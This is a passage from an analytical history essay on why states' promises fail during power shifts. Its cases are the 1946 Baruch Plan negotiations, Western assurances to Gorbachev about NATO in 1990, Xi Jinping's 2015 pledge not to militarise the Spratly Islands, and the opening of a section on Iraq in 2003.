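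Much of the argument was about the order of the steps. In 1922 the naval powers had scrapped their ships at the same time. The American plan of 1946 put international control first and American disarmament last, and the Soviet plan reversed that order.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. A month later in Moscow, the Soviet Union agreed to set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which was to work in stages, each building confidence for the next. The stages were already a sensitive subject in Washington. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, left key passages about them out of the proposal he took to Moscow. This upset President Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

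Byrnes then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to prepare the American position. The committee passed the work to five consultants, who included David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity company, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, rejected a ban policed only by inspectors. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. If a country was found running such a plant itself, nobody would have to argue about what the plant was for.

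The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. The consultants admitted that its guards could not defend a plant against the country it stood in. But if one country seized the plants on its soil, its rivals could seize theirs, and all of them would start making bombs from roughly the same position. The completed system would therefore have depended little on anyone's good intentions. As the consultants also admitted, other nations' only protection from American bombs in 1946 was "the security that resides in our own peaceful purposes" or secret projects of their own.

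The plan depended on the consultants' belief that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in material that made it very hard to use in a bomb but left it usable in a power station. Other scientists criticised the idea almost at once, and it has never worked well enough to rely on.

The larger difficulty was getting from an American monopoly to this balance. The Authority would begin with uranium mines, go on to factories, and deal with explosives last. The consultants said that governments could negotiate much of the schedule, but did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop when the talks began or when the Authority opened. If the effort collapsed halfway, the consultants wrote, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard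 to atomic weapons". They meant this to reassure Americans, but the State Department published the report and sold it for twenty cents, so Soviet officials could read it too.

### Baruch's terms

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he made several changes. He left most mining and refining to private companies and national governments, under the Authority's supervision. He also insisted that punishment for violators be certain. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against itself, so Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters.

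In his speech of 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a system of control was working and penalties for violations were set. Before a country gave up "any winning weapons", he said, "it must have more than words to reassure it". He was thinking of American fears, but the Soviet Union could have said the same about the American promise to disarm at the end of the process.

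Removing the veto would have changed less than Baruch thought. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, without a vote. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) agree in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the veto was strategically irrelevant.

The proposed sanctions were also lopsided. If the Soviet Union had cheated, the United States and its allies could have punished it. If the United States had refused to take the last step, it would still have had the world's only atomic bombs, and no majority at the UN could have forced it to give them up. This is close to Schweller's objection to Ikenberry, that an institution independent of the leading state is too weak to bind it. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought the controlling body would in reality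 probably be American rather than independent.

### Gromyko's reversed order

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), countries would destroy their stocks within three months of signing, and a committee would consider how to organise control and sanctions. A newspaper report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, adds that each country would have six months to pass its own laws against violations. The Soviet government insisted on keeping the veto.

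Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. The American ambassador in Moscow called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said that it obscured the basic issue of inspection (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). Gromyko replied to such criticism in July by in effect asking the United States to disarm on trust. He told a committee that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but that Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the only real guarantee was cooperation among nations (N.Z. Press Association, *Atomic Energy Control*).

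The table sets out roughly what each country would have been left with if the other had stopped cooperating during a given stage.

| Stage | The United States, if the Soviet Union quit | The Soviet Union, if the United States quit |
|---|---|---|
| **American order** | | |
| Talks | Bombs, factories and nearly all its know-how | A secret bomb project and some American theory |
| Survey of uranium, with inspection | The same, plus knowledge of Soviet mines and plants | A bomb project that was no longer secret |
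| Authority runs plants in many countries | Bombs, and plants it could seize | No bombs, but plants it could seize |
| United States gives up its bombs | Plants it could seize, and experience of making bombs | Plants it could seize, and less experience |
| **Soviet order** | | |
| United States destroys its bombs | Factories and know-how, but no bombs | A secret bomb project, and no means of checking American stocks |
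| Governments work out controls | Depends on what they agreed | Depends on what they agreed |

The second stage of the American sequence was the most dangerous for the Soviet Union. Wallace told Truman that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could then have walked away having given up very little. The survey would have covered American uranium too, so it was not quite as one-sided as Wallace suggested. But a map of Soviet mines would have shown American bombers what to attack.

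Gromyko's sequence put the risk on the United States, but his treaty would not have given the Soviet Union much security either. Without inspectors, Soviet leaders could not have known whether the Americans had destroyed every bomb. And as Gromyko presented it, the treaty required destroying weapons but did not cover the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which could have made more.

The two governments could in principle have taken smaller steps in turn. For example, the United States might have stopped making bombs when the uranium survey began, while keeping those it had. The consultants' report left room for a schedule like that, but Baruch's terms did not. Zaidi and Dafoe think a fair exchange would have been easier to find if the two countries had been equally strong in both atomic and conventional forces. With battleships, each navy could give up ships of a kind the others also had.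 In 1946 the United States would have been trading bombs for Soviet secrets, and their relative value was hard to judge.

### Bombs, tests and a secret programme

The American lead was much smaller than most people believed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had about seven bombs in January 1946, while a military plan written that month assumed 196. Secrecy was so tight that even Truman did not know the number, and he was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. The stockpile was 13 bombs at the end of that year and about 50 in 1948.

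On 1 July 1946, just over two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July it exploded another there under water. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the tests as an example of the American armed services competing for influence over atomic weapons. If so, the timing was probably not meant as a message to Moscow, but a Soviet official could hardly have been expected to see it that way. *Pravda* asked why Baruch's plan let the United States go on making bombs through most of the transition.

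The Soviet Union was no more restrained. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and it continued throughout the talks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to the Manhattan Project from Britain, had passed secrets to the Soviets, and news of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned many Americans against sharing any atomic knowledge. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation of the official American history of the bomb.

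The United States also had a reason to keep its bombs even if the Soviets never built any, because it was sending its soldiers home while the Red Army was still in the middle of Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, says that for this reason Washington refused to surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Even if every country had kept its promises under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have lost its main counterweight to the Soviet army, which would have stayed the same size. Baruch had wanted to include general disarmament, and the ambassador in Moscow suggested offering to discuss all weapons of war. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed general disarmament himself in October.

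### Did anyone want an agreement?

The order of steps would not have mattered if Stalin was going to refuse any plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, examines documents from Stalin's files. In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The next month Molotov proposed adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved within two days. But these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, and needed a coherent alternative to do it. He does not take the change as a sign that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

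Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The second remark fits the commitment problem, since it implies that Stalin refused partly because he did not believe the American promise. The first would be true even if Stalin had trusted Truman and wanted a bomb for other reasons. Gromyko's recollection is not enough to establish whether distrust or other reasons mattered more, and he had an interest in making the Soviet bomb look like a response to American policy.

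In January 1952 the Soviet delegation proposed that the ban and international control take effect at the same time, which nominally settled the dispute over which should come first. But the delegation still would not let the control agency interfere in countries' domestic affairs. By then both the United States and the Soviet Union had bombs, so this is imperfect evidence about 1946, but it suggests that intrusive inspection was at least as great an obstacle as the sequence. Stalin had reason to fear inspectors under any schedule, because they might have exposed his bomb project and weakened his hold on a closed society.

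Some historians instead doubt that the American side was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe mention one reading that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda, expecting the Soviets to refuse. The more common view among the historians they cite is that he thought his terms were the best the United States could safely offer and was content with no deal, which would leave the country ahead for decades. Truman lost interest by the middle of 1946 as he came to see Soviet policy as aggressive. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a later study by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the plan an "early, serious attempt" at control. That description fits the consultants, who seem to have believed in their scheme, better than it fits Baruch.

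General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, encouraged this complacency. From late 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and he convinced Truman that the American monopoly would last. In 1948 Groves was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The consultants had argued that the United States should trade its monopoly for a lasting system because it would lose the monopoly anyway, much like Ikenberry's argument that a leading state binds itself because it expects to decline. Their argument had little force with people who thought the monopoly would last a generation, and those people had little reason to make the American promise easier to believe.

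Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that an agreement faced so many obstacles that better policymaking would probably not have produced one. If they are right, the plan may have failed for other reasons, even if the American promise was as hard to believe as the models imply.

### Why the United States did not attack first

The United States was far ahead in atomic weapons, but it could foresee losing power as the Soviet Union developed its own bomb. It was therefore the declining state, and the Soviet Union could not credibly promise to stay without a bomb. Some American generals, including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before the Soviet Union acquired one. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, wrote in 1947 that the years before any rival could attack with weapons of mass destruction were "our years of opportunity". In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell,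 who had been a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States make Moscow choose between accepting the Baruch Plan and having its atomic plants bombed.

The government did none of this, partly because the United States might not have won. Zaidi and Dafoe note that it had few bombs, had trouble assembling and delivering them, and did not know where to drop them. The Soviet Union still had 175 divisions after demobilising. It would probably have overrun much of Europe and held it for at least a year, and millions of people would have died.

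By Powell's condition, if a war would have destroyed two-fifths of everything in dispute, a patient declining state would prefer war only if its chance of winning were about to fall by more than 67 percentage points (0.4/0.6) in one step. With seven bombs and no list of targets, the United States may have had less than a 67 percent chance of winning to begin with, so its monopoly on the bomb may not have given it a decisive strategic advantage.

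American planners also misjudged when the shift would come. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The American stock was growing, so a war in 1948 looked more winnable than one in 1946, and a war in 1950 would presumably have looked better still. A government in that position does best to wait until just before its rival gets the bomb, but the American government knew too little about the Soviet programme to recognise that moment. Many officials were confident enough to oppose even building a system to detect Soviet tests. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of them.

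American officials also had easier ways to slow the Soviet Union down. Groves was secretly buying up the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States and its allies controlled 97 percent of output. Others expected to stay ahead by building better bombs, much as Britain had stayed ahead of Germany by building more ships. Many officials worried more about Soviet expansion than about the Soviet bomb, and thought alliances and economic aid to Europe could contain that expansion.

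All of this is compatible with the theory but barely tests it. The costs of war were so high and the estimates so wrong that the models would have allowed for peace almost regardless of how American leaders felt about preventive war. The models also leave out some of the reasons for restraint. The public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home, and some policymakers thought an unprovoked attack would violate American principles.

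The timing of the debate also fits the theory poorly. Talk of preventive war should have been most common before the Soviet Union had a bomb, when an attack could still have prevented one. But it grew appreciably among the American public only after 1950, and *Newsweek* reported in February 1950 that some members of Congress were speculating about it for the first time. The Soviet arsenal was still small then, so an attack might still have looked better than waiting. Even so, people seem to have reacted more to the actual Soviet bomb than to earlier predictions of one.

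## Two unwritten promises: NATO in 1990 and the Spratly Islands in 2015

In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" to the east if a united Germany could belong to the alliance. Nine years later NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. In September 2015 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said in Washington that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and within three years it had put missiles on them. Each man spoke for a side that was gaining strength. Baker and Xi gave their assurances aloud, and people still argue about what they covered, whereas the naval treaty of 1922 listed the ships each country would scrap.

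### Baker's talk with Gorbachev

Germany had been two states since 1949. West Germany belonged to NATO and East Germany to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance. After the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, East Germany began to collapse, and by February 1990 both Washington and Moscow expected the two states to unite. The Soviet Union was losing power quickly, but it still had an army in East Germany and, as one of the four victors of 1945, a say in any settlement. President George H. W. Bush wanted all of Germany in NATO. His officials worried that the West Germans might give up membership in exchange for a quick deal with Moscow.

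The idea of a limit on NATO came from the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher. In a speech on 31 January, he proposed that NATO rule out expanding towards the Soviet border and that East German territory stay outside its military structures. Philip Zelikow, who handled European security on Bush's National Security Council staff, explains Genscher's thinking in the forum *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order* (Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues, 2024). Genscher expected NATO and the Warsaw Pact to merge into a new security system based on the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), a forum of 35 countries. Because he thought NATO might soon disappear, he could easily promise not to enlarge it. But he was also thinking of countries beyond East Germany. On 6 February he told the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that the Russians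 needed some assurance that if Poland left the Warsaw Pact one day, it would not join NATO the next.

Baker had heard Genscher's proposal before he went to Moscow. On the morning of 9 February he told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that there would have to be "iron-clad guarantees" that NATO's jurisdiction or forces would not move eastward. This comes from *NATO Expansion* (2017), a collection of declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University.

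Baker then met Gorbachev. According to the Gorbachev Foundation's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker*, he began by warning that a neutral Germany might build its own nuclear weapons. He said the Soviet Union and other countries needed guarantees that "not an inch of NATO's present military jurisdiction" would spread eastward, then repeated the point. Finally he asked whether Gorbachev would prefer a united Germany outside NATO, with no American troops, or one inside NATO, with a guarantee that NATO's jurisdiction or troops would not spread east of the present boundary. He said Gorbachev need not answer at once. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet leadership would think it over, but that it went without saying that "a broadening of the NATO zone is not acceptable". Baker said, "We agree with that."

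Baker has always maintained that his question was hypothetical. That doesn't fully settle the matter, because he replied "We agree with that" to a condition Gorbachev had set. But neither man acted as though they had a deal. Baker said that somebody might find a better plan and that he did not yet have the Germans' agreement. Gorbachev said it was impossible to draw a conclusion yet.

The same day, Bush's deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, asked the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, about the idea that NATO troops would move no further east. Kryuchkov answered that even the parts of the proposal Moscow liked would need guarantees, because the Americans had taught the Soviets the importance of verification in arms control. His advice had no effect on this point. Gorbachev never asked for a written pledge, as the editors of the Soviet record note.

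### What other Western leaders said

The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, met Gorbachev on 10 February and told him that NATO "should not expand the sphere of its activity". At that meeting Gorbachev accepted German unification in principle. Genscher meanwhile told Shevardnadze that NATO would not expand to the east, and added that this applied "in general" as well as to East Germany. The West German foreign ministry's memorandum of the conversation is the clearest evidence that a Western minister gave the Soviets an assurance about all of Eastern Europe. It appears in a footnote to Adomeit (2018), *NATO's Eastward Enlargement*, which argues that there was no such promise. Adomeit regards the remark as exploratory, and Genscher describes such conversations in his memoirs as soundings.

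Later assurances were warmer but less definite. In May Baker gave Gorbachev nine points, which included keeping Germany free of nuclear weapons and taking Soviet security into account. He also said that the United States was no longer trying to separate Eastern Europe from the Soviet Union. Margaret Thatcher suggested that the Soviet Union could help shape Europe's future through the CSCE. The National Security Archive calls all this a "cascade of assurances", but many of the statements it counts do not mention who could join NATO. Hurd, for example, promised to do nothing to harm Soviet "interests and dignity", which left open whether Poland might be a member in ten years.

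Two statements in 1991 were more specific. When the Soviet defence minister asked about East European interest in joining NATO, the British prime minister, John Major, answered that nothing of the sort would happen. In July NATO's secretary-general, Manfred Wörner, told visiting Russian legislators that he and 13 of the 16 members opposed expansion. These statements are good evidence of Western policy at the time, but they cannot have persuaded Gorbachev to accept a united Germany in NATO, because his government had signed the treaty on Germany in September 1990.

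### What the treaty put in writing

The two German states and the four Allied powers of World War II signed the treaty on 12 September 1990. The table compares the treaty's terms with what Western leaders had told the Soviets.

| Subject | What Western leaders said | What the treaty contains |
|---|---|---|
| German armed forces | Their size would have a limit | No more than 370,000 people |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Germany would stay non-nuclear | Germany renounces all three kinds |
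| Eastern Germany | NATO's forces would not move in | No foreign troops or nuclear weapons |
| The rest of Eastern Europe | Genscher said NATO would not expand there | Nothing |
| Europe's security system | NATO would be more political and the CSCE stronger | Nothing binding |

NATO moved east under this treaty, with Soviet consent, because all of Germany became a member. The historian Mary Sarotte, whose book *Not One Inch* is the subject of the 2024 forum, says the settlement "codified the opposite" of the pledge Russian leaders describe. The restriction on eastern Germany was much narrower than Baker's first formula. It barred foreign soldiers and nuclear weapons but allowed German troops under NATO command once the Soviet army had left.

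The limits on Germany were precise. The treaty text in German History in Documents and Images' *Two Plus Four Treaty on Germany* (1990) caps ground, air and naval forces at a combined 370,000, which a foreign government could check by counting. Germany has kept its forces far below that ceiling and has not built any of the forbidden weapons. This may reflect what Germany wanted more than the power of a written text, since both German states had already renounced the weapons and the treaty only reaffirmed it. The limits also applied to a country that was signing the treaty, whereas a promise about Poland would have been made by other governments about the future choices of a country that was not part of the negotiations.

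This may be one reason Gorbachev did not ask for it. In 1975 the CSCE countries, including the Soviet Union, had recognised every state's right to belong to an alliance or not, and Gorbachev relied on that principle when he let Germany choose NATO. Demanding that NATO exclude Poland would also have suggested that he expected Poland to leave the Warsaw Pact. Adomeit points out that in early 1990 both sides thought the Pact would survive. Czechoslovakia's new president, Václav Havel, wanted to dissolve both alliances, and the Polish prime minister was willing to consider letting Soviet troops stay in Poland as protection against Germany.

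Gorbachev's aide Andrei Grachev later wrote that the bargaining over Germany and NATO was mostly about form. He said Gorbachev wanted time for Soviet opinion to adjust and some political compensation for helping to end the Cold War. If so, Gorbachev might have accepted German unity on much the same terms even if no one had said anything about NATO's future. He believed that the Soviet Union needed to join Europe's economy and that it could do so through Germany.

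A declining state is better off getting promises in writing while it still has something to trade for them. In 1990 the Soviet Union could still delay a German settlement. Once it had signed the treaty and brought its soldiers home, it had little left to offer in exchange for a promise that NATO would not admit Poland.

### New governments in Washington and Moscow

American officials were already discussing adding other members to NATO by October 1990. The Defense Department wanted to leave "the door ajar" for Eastern Europe, while the State Department opposed organising an anti-Soviet coalition that reached the Soviet border. The Bush administration sided with the State Department, so for the time being its policy matched what Soviet leaders had heard.

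Almost everyone involved in the 1990 talks then lost office. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, Gorbachev's presidency ended with the Soviet Union that December, and Bush lost the 1992 election. According to War on the Rocks' *Promises Made, Promises Broken*, misunderstandings between their successors, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, contributed more to the later bitterness over NATO than the 1990 talks did.

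The most important of these arose in October 1993, when Clinton's secretary of state, Warren Christopher, went to Moscow to explain the Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation open to all the former Soviet states. Earlier that day he had told the Russian foreign minister that there would be "no predetermined new members" of NATO. Yeltsin welcomed the plan with relief and seems to have understood it as a substitute for enlargement. The National Security Archive's *Russian president led to believe Partnership for Peace was alternative* recounts that the American diplomat Strobe Talbott thought Yeltsin had heard only what he wanted to hear. The Americans meant that the partnership would come first and enlargement later.

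Clinton kept reassuring Yeltsin through 1994 that any enlargement would be slow and without surprises. He was promising less than Genscher had, because he assumed that NATO could grow. By that autumn American policymakers were playing down the partnership as an alternative to enlargement. John Herbst, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, thinks it was no coincidence that Clinton decided on enlargement only after December 1994, when Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had committed to giving up the nuclear weapons on their soil. Washington also put off some steps toward enlargement until Yeltsin had won re-election in 1996.

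In 1997 Yeltsin told Clinton that enlargement was a mistake but that he saw no alternative to signing an agreement with NATO. Russia could not punish NATO for a breach. It could have cooperated less on arms control, but it needed Western money and goodwill more than NATO needed its consent. Clinton offered Yeltsin a place in the Group of 7 and a joint council with NATO. That July NATO invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join, and they became members in March 1999.

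Clinton's officials had no legal duty to honour what Baker had told Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. A treaty binds the state, so the German limits applied to every later chancellor, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's rights under them. A remark in conversation has effect only if the next government knows about it and agrees with it. Haldane had a similar worry in 1912, that Tirpitz might replace Bethmann Hollweg. Even if each new government has an 80 percent chance of keeping an inherited promise, the promise has only about a 51 percent chance of surviving three changes of government (0.8³). In a democracy, a rival knows in advance when the first change may come.

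Writing a promise down does not fully solve this problem. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, and in 2002 George W. Bush's government withdrew from it, as its terms allowed. Russia later counted the withdrawal among its grievances, along with NATO's enlargement.

### Did circumstances release the West?

Even if Western leaders did promise to keep NATO where it was, one could argue that the promise lapsed when circumstances changed. Genscher's idea had depended on NATO and the Warsaw Pact both fading into a common system, but the Warsaw Pact collapsed. The countries between Germany and Russia became free to choose their alliances, and most wanted to join NATO.

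Herbst thinks Russia's behaviour gave them good reason. He writes that, from the moment the Soviet Union dissolved, Russian leaders backed armed separatists in Georgia and Moldova to pressure those governments, years before NATO seriously discussed new members. In his view, enlargement protected weak states from a stronger one, and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine vindicated it. Zelikow, who opposed rapid enlargement at the time, describes the new commitments in the same forum as gestures of solidarity that met no concrete threat and served no military plan.

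Both may be partly right, since Poland could have had long-term fears without needing any troops in 1997. There is no agreed standard for settling the argument because nobody in 1990 specified which events would end the assurance. Without terms like the wartime and withdrawal clauses of the 1922 naval treaty, the stronger side decides for itself when circumstances have changed enough to release it from its promise.

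### Did the United States break a promise?

Zelikow says that since he and Condoleezza Rice published the details of the talks in 1995, no one has seriously disputed who said what to whom. Scholars disagree about what the words meant and how much they mattered.

In *Deal or No Deal*, the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson (2016) argues that the United States did give an assurance. He points out that governments routinely rely on informal understandings, and that American officials repeated theirs through the spring, summer and autumn of 1990. They indicated that NATO would stay where it was and that Europe's new security system would include the Soviet Union. Shifrinson concludes that enlargement violated the "spirit" of the negotiations. He also accuses the United States of duplicity, because it was privately taking positions that would leave it free to expand its role in Europe. If he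 is right, Washington behaved much like the rising state in the bargaining models, which will promise whatever keeps the peace until the shift in power is over. He leaves open whether Soviet leaders believed the assurance.

Mark Kramer, a historian who edits the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, had argued in 2009 that enlargement into Eastern Europe "never came up during the negotiations", and he replied to Shifrinson in a 2017 exchange, *NATO Enlargement*. The editor's introduction to the 2024 forum in Kramer's journal argues for this view. According to the introduction, Baker was talking about East Germany, where he expected NATO to accept a special military status for an interim period, and declassified Soviet documents confirm that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze understood him that way. Adomeit adds that "military jurisdiction" referred to NATO's integrated command, and that Vladimir Putin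 took a 1990 speech by Wörner out of context in 2007, when he quoted it as a guarantee that NATO's army would not go beyond German territory. Wörner had been discussing where NATO and Soviet troops would be stationed within Germany.

The National Security Archive's editors reply that Baker, a careful lawyer, never mentioned East Germany in the passages about NATO. That is true of the Soviet record, but the whole exchange was about how to unite Germany, so he may have thought he did not need to mention it. Kramer's reading of Baker is therefore more natural. Kramer's claim that wider enlargement never came up is harder to accept, because Genscher raised it with Shevardnadze.

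Sarotte holds a middle position. She rejects Putin's account as a "betrayal myth" and says Gorbachev never got a promise to freeze NATO's borders. But she thinks Genscher and Baker were already discussing NATO's relationship with Eastern Europe in February 1990, and that Clinton should have relied on the Partnership for Peace for longer. Zelikow agrees with her about Clinton but disagrees that Genscher and Baker were discussing Eastern Europe that February.

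Gorbachev's testimony supports both sides. In 2009 he told a German newspaper that Kohl, Baker and others had assured him that NATO would not move "one centimetre to the east". In 2014 he said that the topic of NATO expansion "was never discussed" in those years. Adomeit treats the second statement as Gorbachev finally admitting the truth. But Gorbachev also said in the autumn of 2014 that enlargement had violated the spirit of the assurances he had received, which is close to Shifrinson's view. Someone who remembers a general impression better than a particular promise might well say all three things.

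The documents prove that Western officials led Soviet leaders to expect that NATO would not expand, and that Genscher, at least, said this applied to all of Eastern Europe. They do not prove that NATO or the United States promised this, and the September treaty replaced the only formula Baker is known to have offered Gorbachev. Putin's charge of a broken guarantee goes well beyond this evidence. NATO's 2014 statement that no evidence for such a pledge "has ever been produced" also goes too far.

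### Xi in the Rose Garden

China, Vietnam, the Philippines and other governments claim parts of the Spratly Islands, which the Chinese call the Nansha. By 2015 China had piled sand and concrete on reefs there to make artificial islands with housing and runways. On 25 September that year, Barack Obama told Xi Jinping at the White House that he had significant concerns about the construction and "the militarization of disputed areas" (Reuters, *Xi denies China turning artificial islands into military bases*, 2015).

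Standing beside Obama in the Rose Garden, Xi replied that the construction did "not target or impact any country and China does not intend to pursue militarization". *China Has No Intention of Militarizing South China Sea* (2015) gives these words in the interpreter's English. Because Xinhua, China's state news agency, repeated them in *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015), China cannot easily say that foreigners misheard Xi.

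China could say that its listeners had misunderstood Xi. A Wall Street Journal report summarised in the Centre for International Law's *South China Sea News Update No. 30* (2015) called his statement China's first public commitment on militarization, but noted that he had not explained what he meant by the term. He might have been ruling out all weapons, or only those that could attack others. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *Why the US-China summit failed on the South China Sea*, a Vietnamese analysis, pointed out that he had used "islands" both for ancient Chinese territory and for the places where China was building, so it was unclear whether he distinguished natural islands from artificial ones. He had also spoken only of the Spratlys, so China did not contradict him when it put anti-aircraft missiles on an island in the Paracels, further north, in February 2016.

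In August 2016, the New York Times article *New Photos Cast Doubt on China's Vow Not to Militarize Disputed Islands* reported on satellite pictures of new aircraft hangars in the Spratlys. That December, a Washington research group, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, published images of anti-aircraft guns on all seven islands China had built there. In May 2018, CNBC, citing American intelligence, reported that China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest. In a later statement, carried in VOVWORLD's *US criticizes China for breaking promises in East Sea*, the State Department listed the anti-ship missiles and expanded military radar, and accused China of "reckless and provocative militarization".

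China did not deny having weapons there. Its defence ministry said in December 2016 that the facilities were necessary, lawful and mainly for defence, and compared them to keeping a slingshot ready when someone swaggers at your front door. Its foreign ministry said much the same about the missiles in 2018. Chinese officials also argued that the United States was the one militarising the area, by sending warships through it. The foreign ministry had already said in April 2015, five months before Xi's statement, that the islands would serve defence needs as well as civilian ones.

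Anti-aircraft guns might fit this explanation, since they work only against nearby aircraft, but missiles that can hit ships hundreds of kilometres away fit it poorly. The appeal to changed circumstances is also weak, because American warships had sailed in the South China Sea for decades before Xi spoke. China could not blame a new government either, because Xi was still in charge.

There is proof that China armed the islands, and China accepts this. Whether it broke a promise depends on Xi's wording. He stated an intention, which he may have held and later changed, and he did not define militarisation. Even so, few listeners in the Rose Garden can have thought his words allowed for anti-ship missiles. The case for a broken assurance is much clearer here than in 1990, because Xi himself departed from a recent public statement he had made about a named place.

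The countries most exposed to the missiles could do little. The Philippines had taken China to an international tribunal over its claims, and in July 2016 the tribunal ruled largely in the Philippines' favour. China rejected the ruling and nobody could enforce it. The United States sent more patrols, and in August 2020 it restricted exports to 24 Chinese companies that had helped to build the islands. By then the runways, hangars and missiles had been in place for two years or more, and the penalty was far too small to make China remove them. Like the islands Stalin demanded from Finland, the territory was itself a source of power, so China's neighbours would be in a weaker position when they next had to decide whether to believe its assurances.

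### Deng's invitation to oppose China

Four decades earlier, Deng Xiaoping, then a Chinese vice-premier, had tried to supply the missing penalty. He spoke to the UN General Assembly on 10 April 1974, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that he personally directed the drafting of the speech. He declared that China was not a superpower and would never seek to be one (Deng (1974), *Speech By Chairman of the Delegation of the People's Republic of China*). If China ever did "play the tyrant in the world", he said, other peoples should expose it, oppose it and help the Chinese people to overthrow it.

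Deng's pledge was unusual because he told his audience how to punish a breach, but China gave up nothing by making it. Other countries were already free to oppose a Chinese tyranny, and Deng gave them no new means of doing so. To bind China, he would have had to hand over something a stronger China would miss. He was also speaking for a poor country that was then too weak to bully the world.

Deng's main target was probably the Soviet Union. He said that a large socialist country would inevitably become a superpower if capitalism returned to it, and he called what China would then be practising "social-imperialism", the standard Chinese insult for Soviet policy. In his theory a socialist China could not be a bully, because it would cease to be socialist if it bullied others. A Chinese government that still calls itself socialist can therefore deny that the condition has ever been met.

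Deng returned to the subject in 1978, when he told some younger foreign visitors that the question was whether China would practise hegemony once it was more developed, and that they would live to see the answer. He added that China would pass its current policy "to our descendants". He had no way to make those descendants keep it, although they have continued to repeat it. At the UN in September 2015, within days of his statement in the Rose Garden, Xi promised that China would never pursue "hegemony, expansion or spheres of influence". Lawfare thought he said this partly to reassure China's neighbours.

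Those neighbours can quote Deng's words. In May 2020 the Philippine newspaper website Philstar (2020) reprinted his passage about opposing China if it bullied others. By then China had missiles on Mischief Reef, which the tribunal had found to be within the Philippines' exclusive economic zone.

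## Iraq in 2003: war over a weapons programme that did not exist

The United States went to war with Iraq on 19 March 2003. President George W. Bush's government said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, was working on a nuclear one, and had ties to al-Qaeda. After the invasion, American search teams found no such weapons and no programme to make them. Satellite images showed that China had armed its islands, but Iraq had no comparable way to show that it lacked these weapons.

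Iraq was poor and much weaker than the United States. It counts as the rising state, R, only because a nuclear weapon would have made it far more dangerous to attack. The United States was the declining state, D, in the limited sense that it would have lost some of its advantage over Iraq.

### When a state chooses to arm

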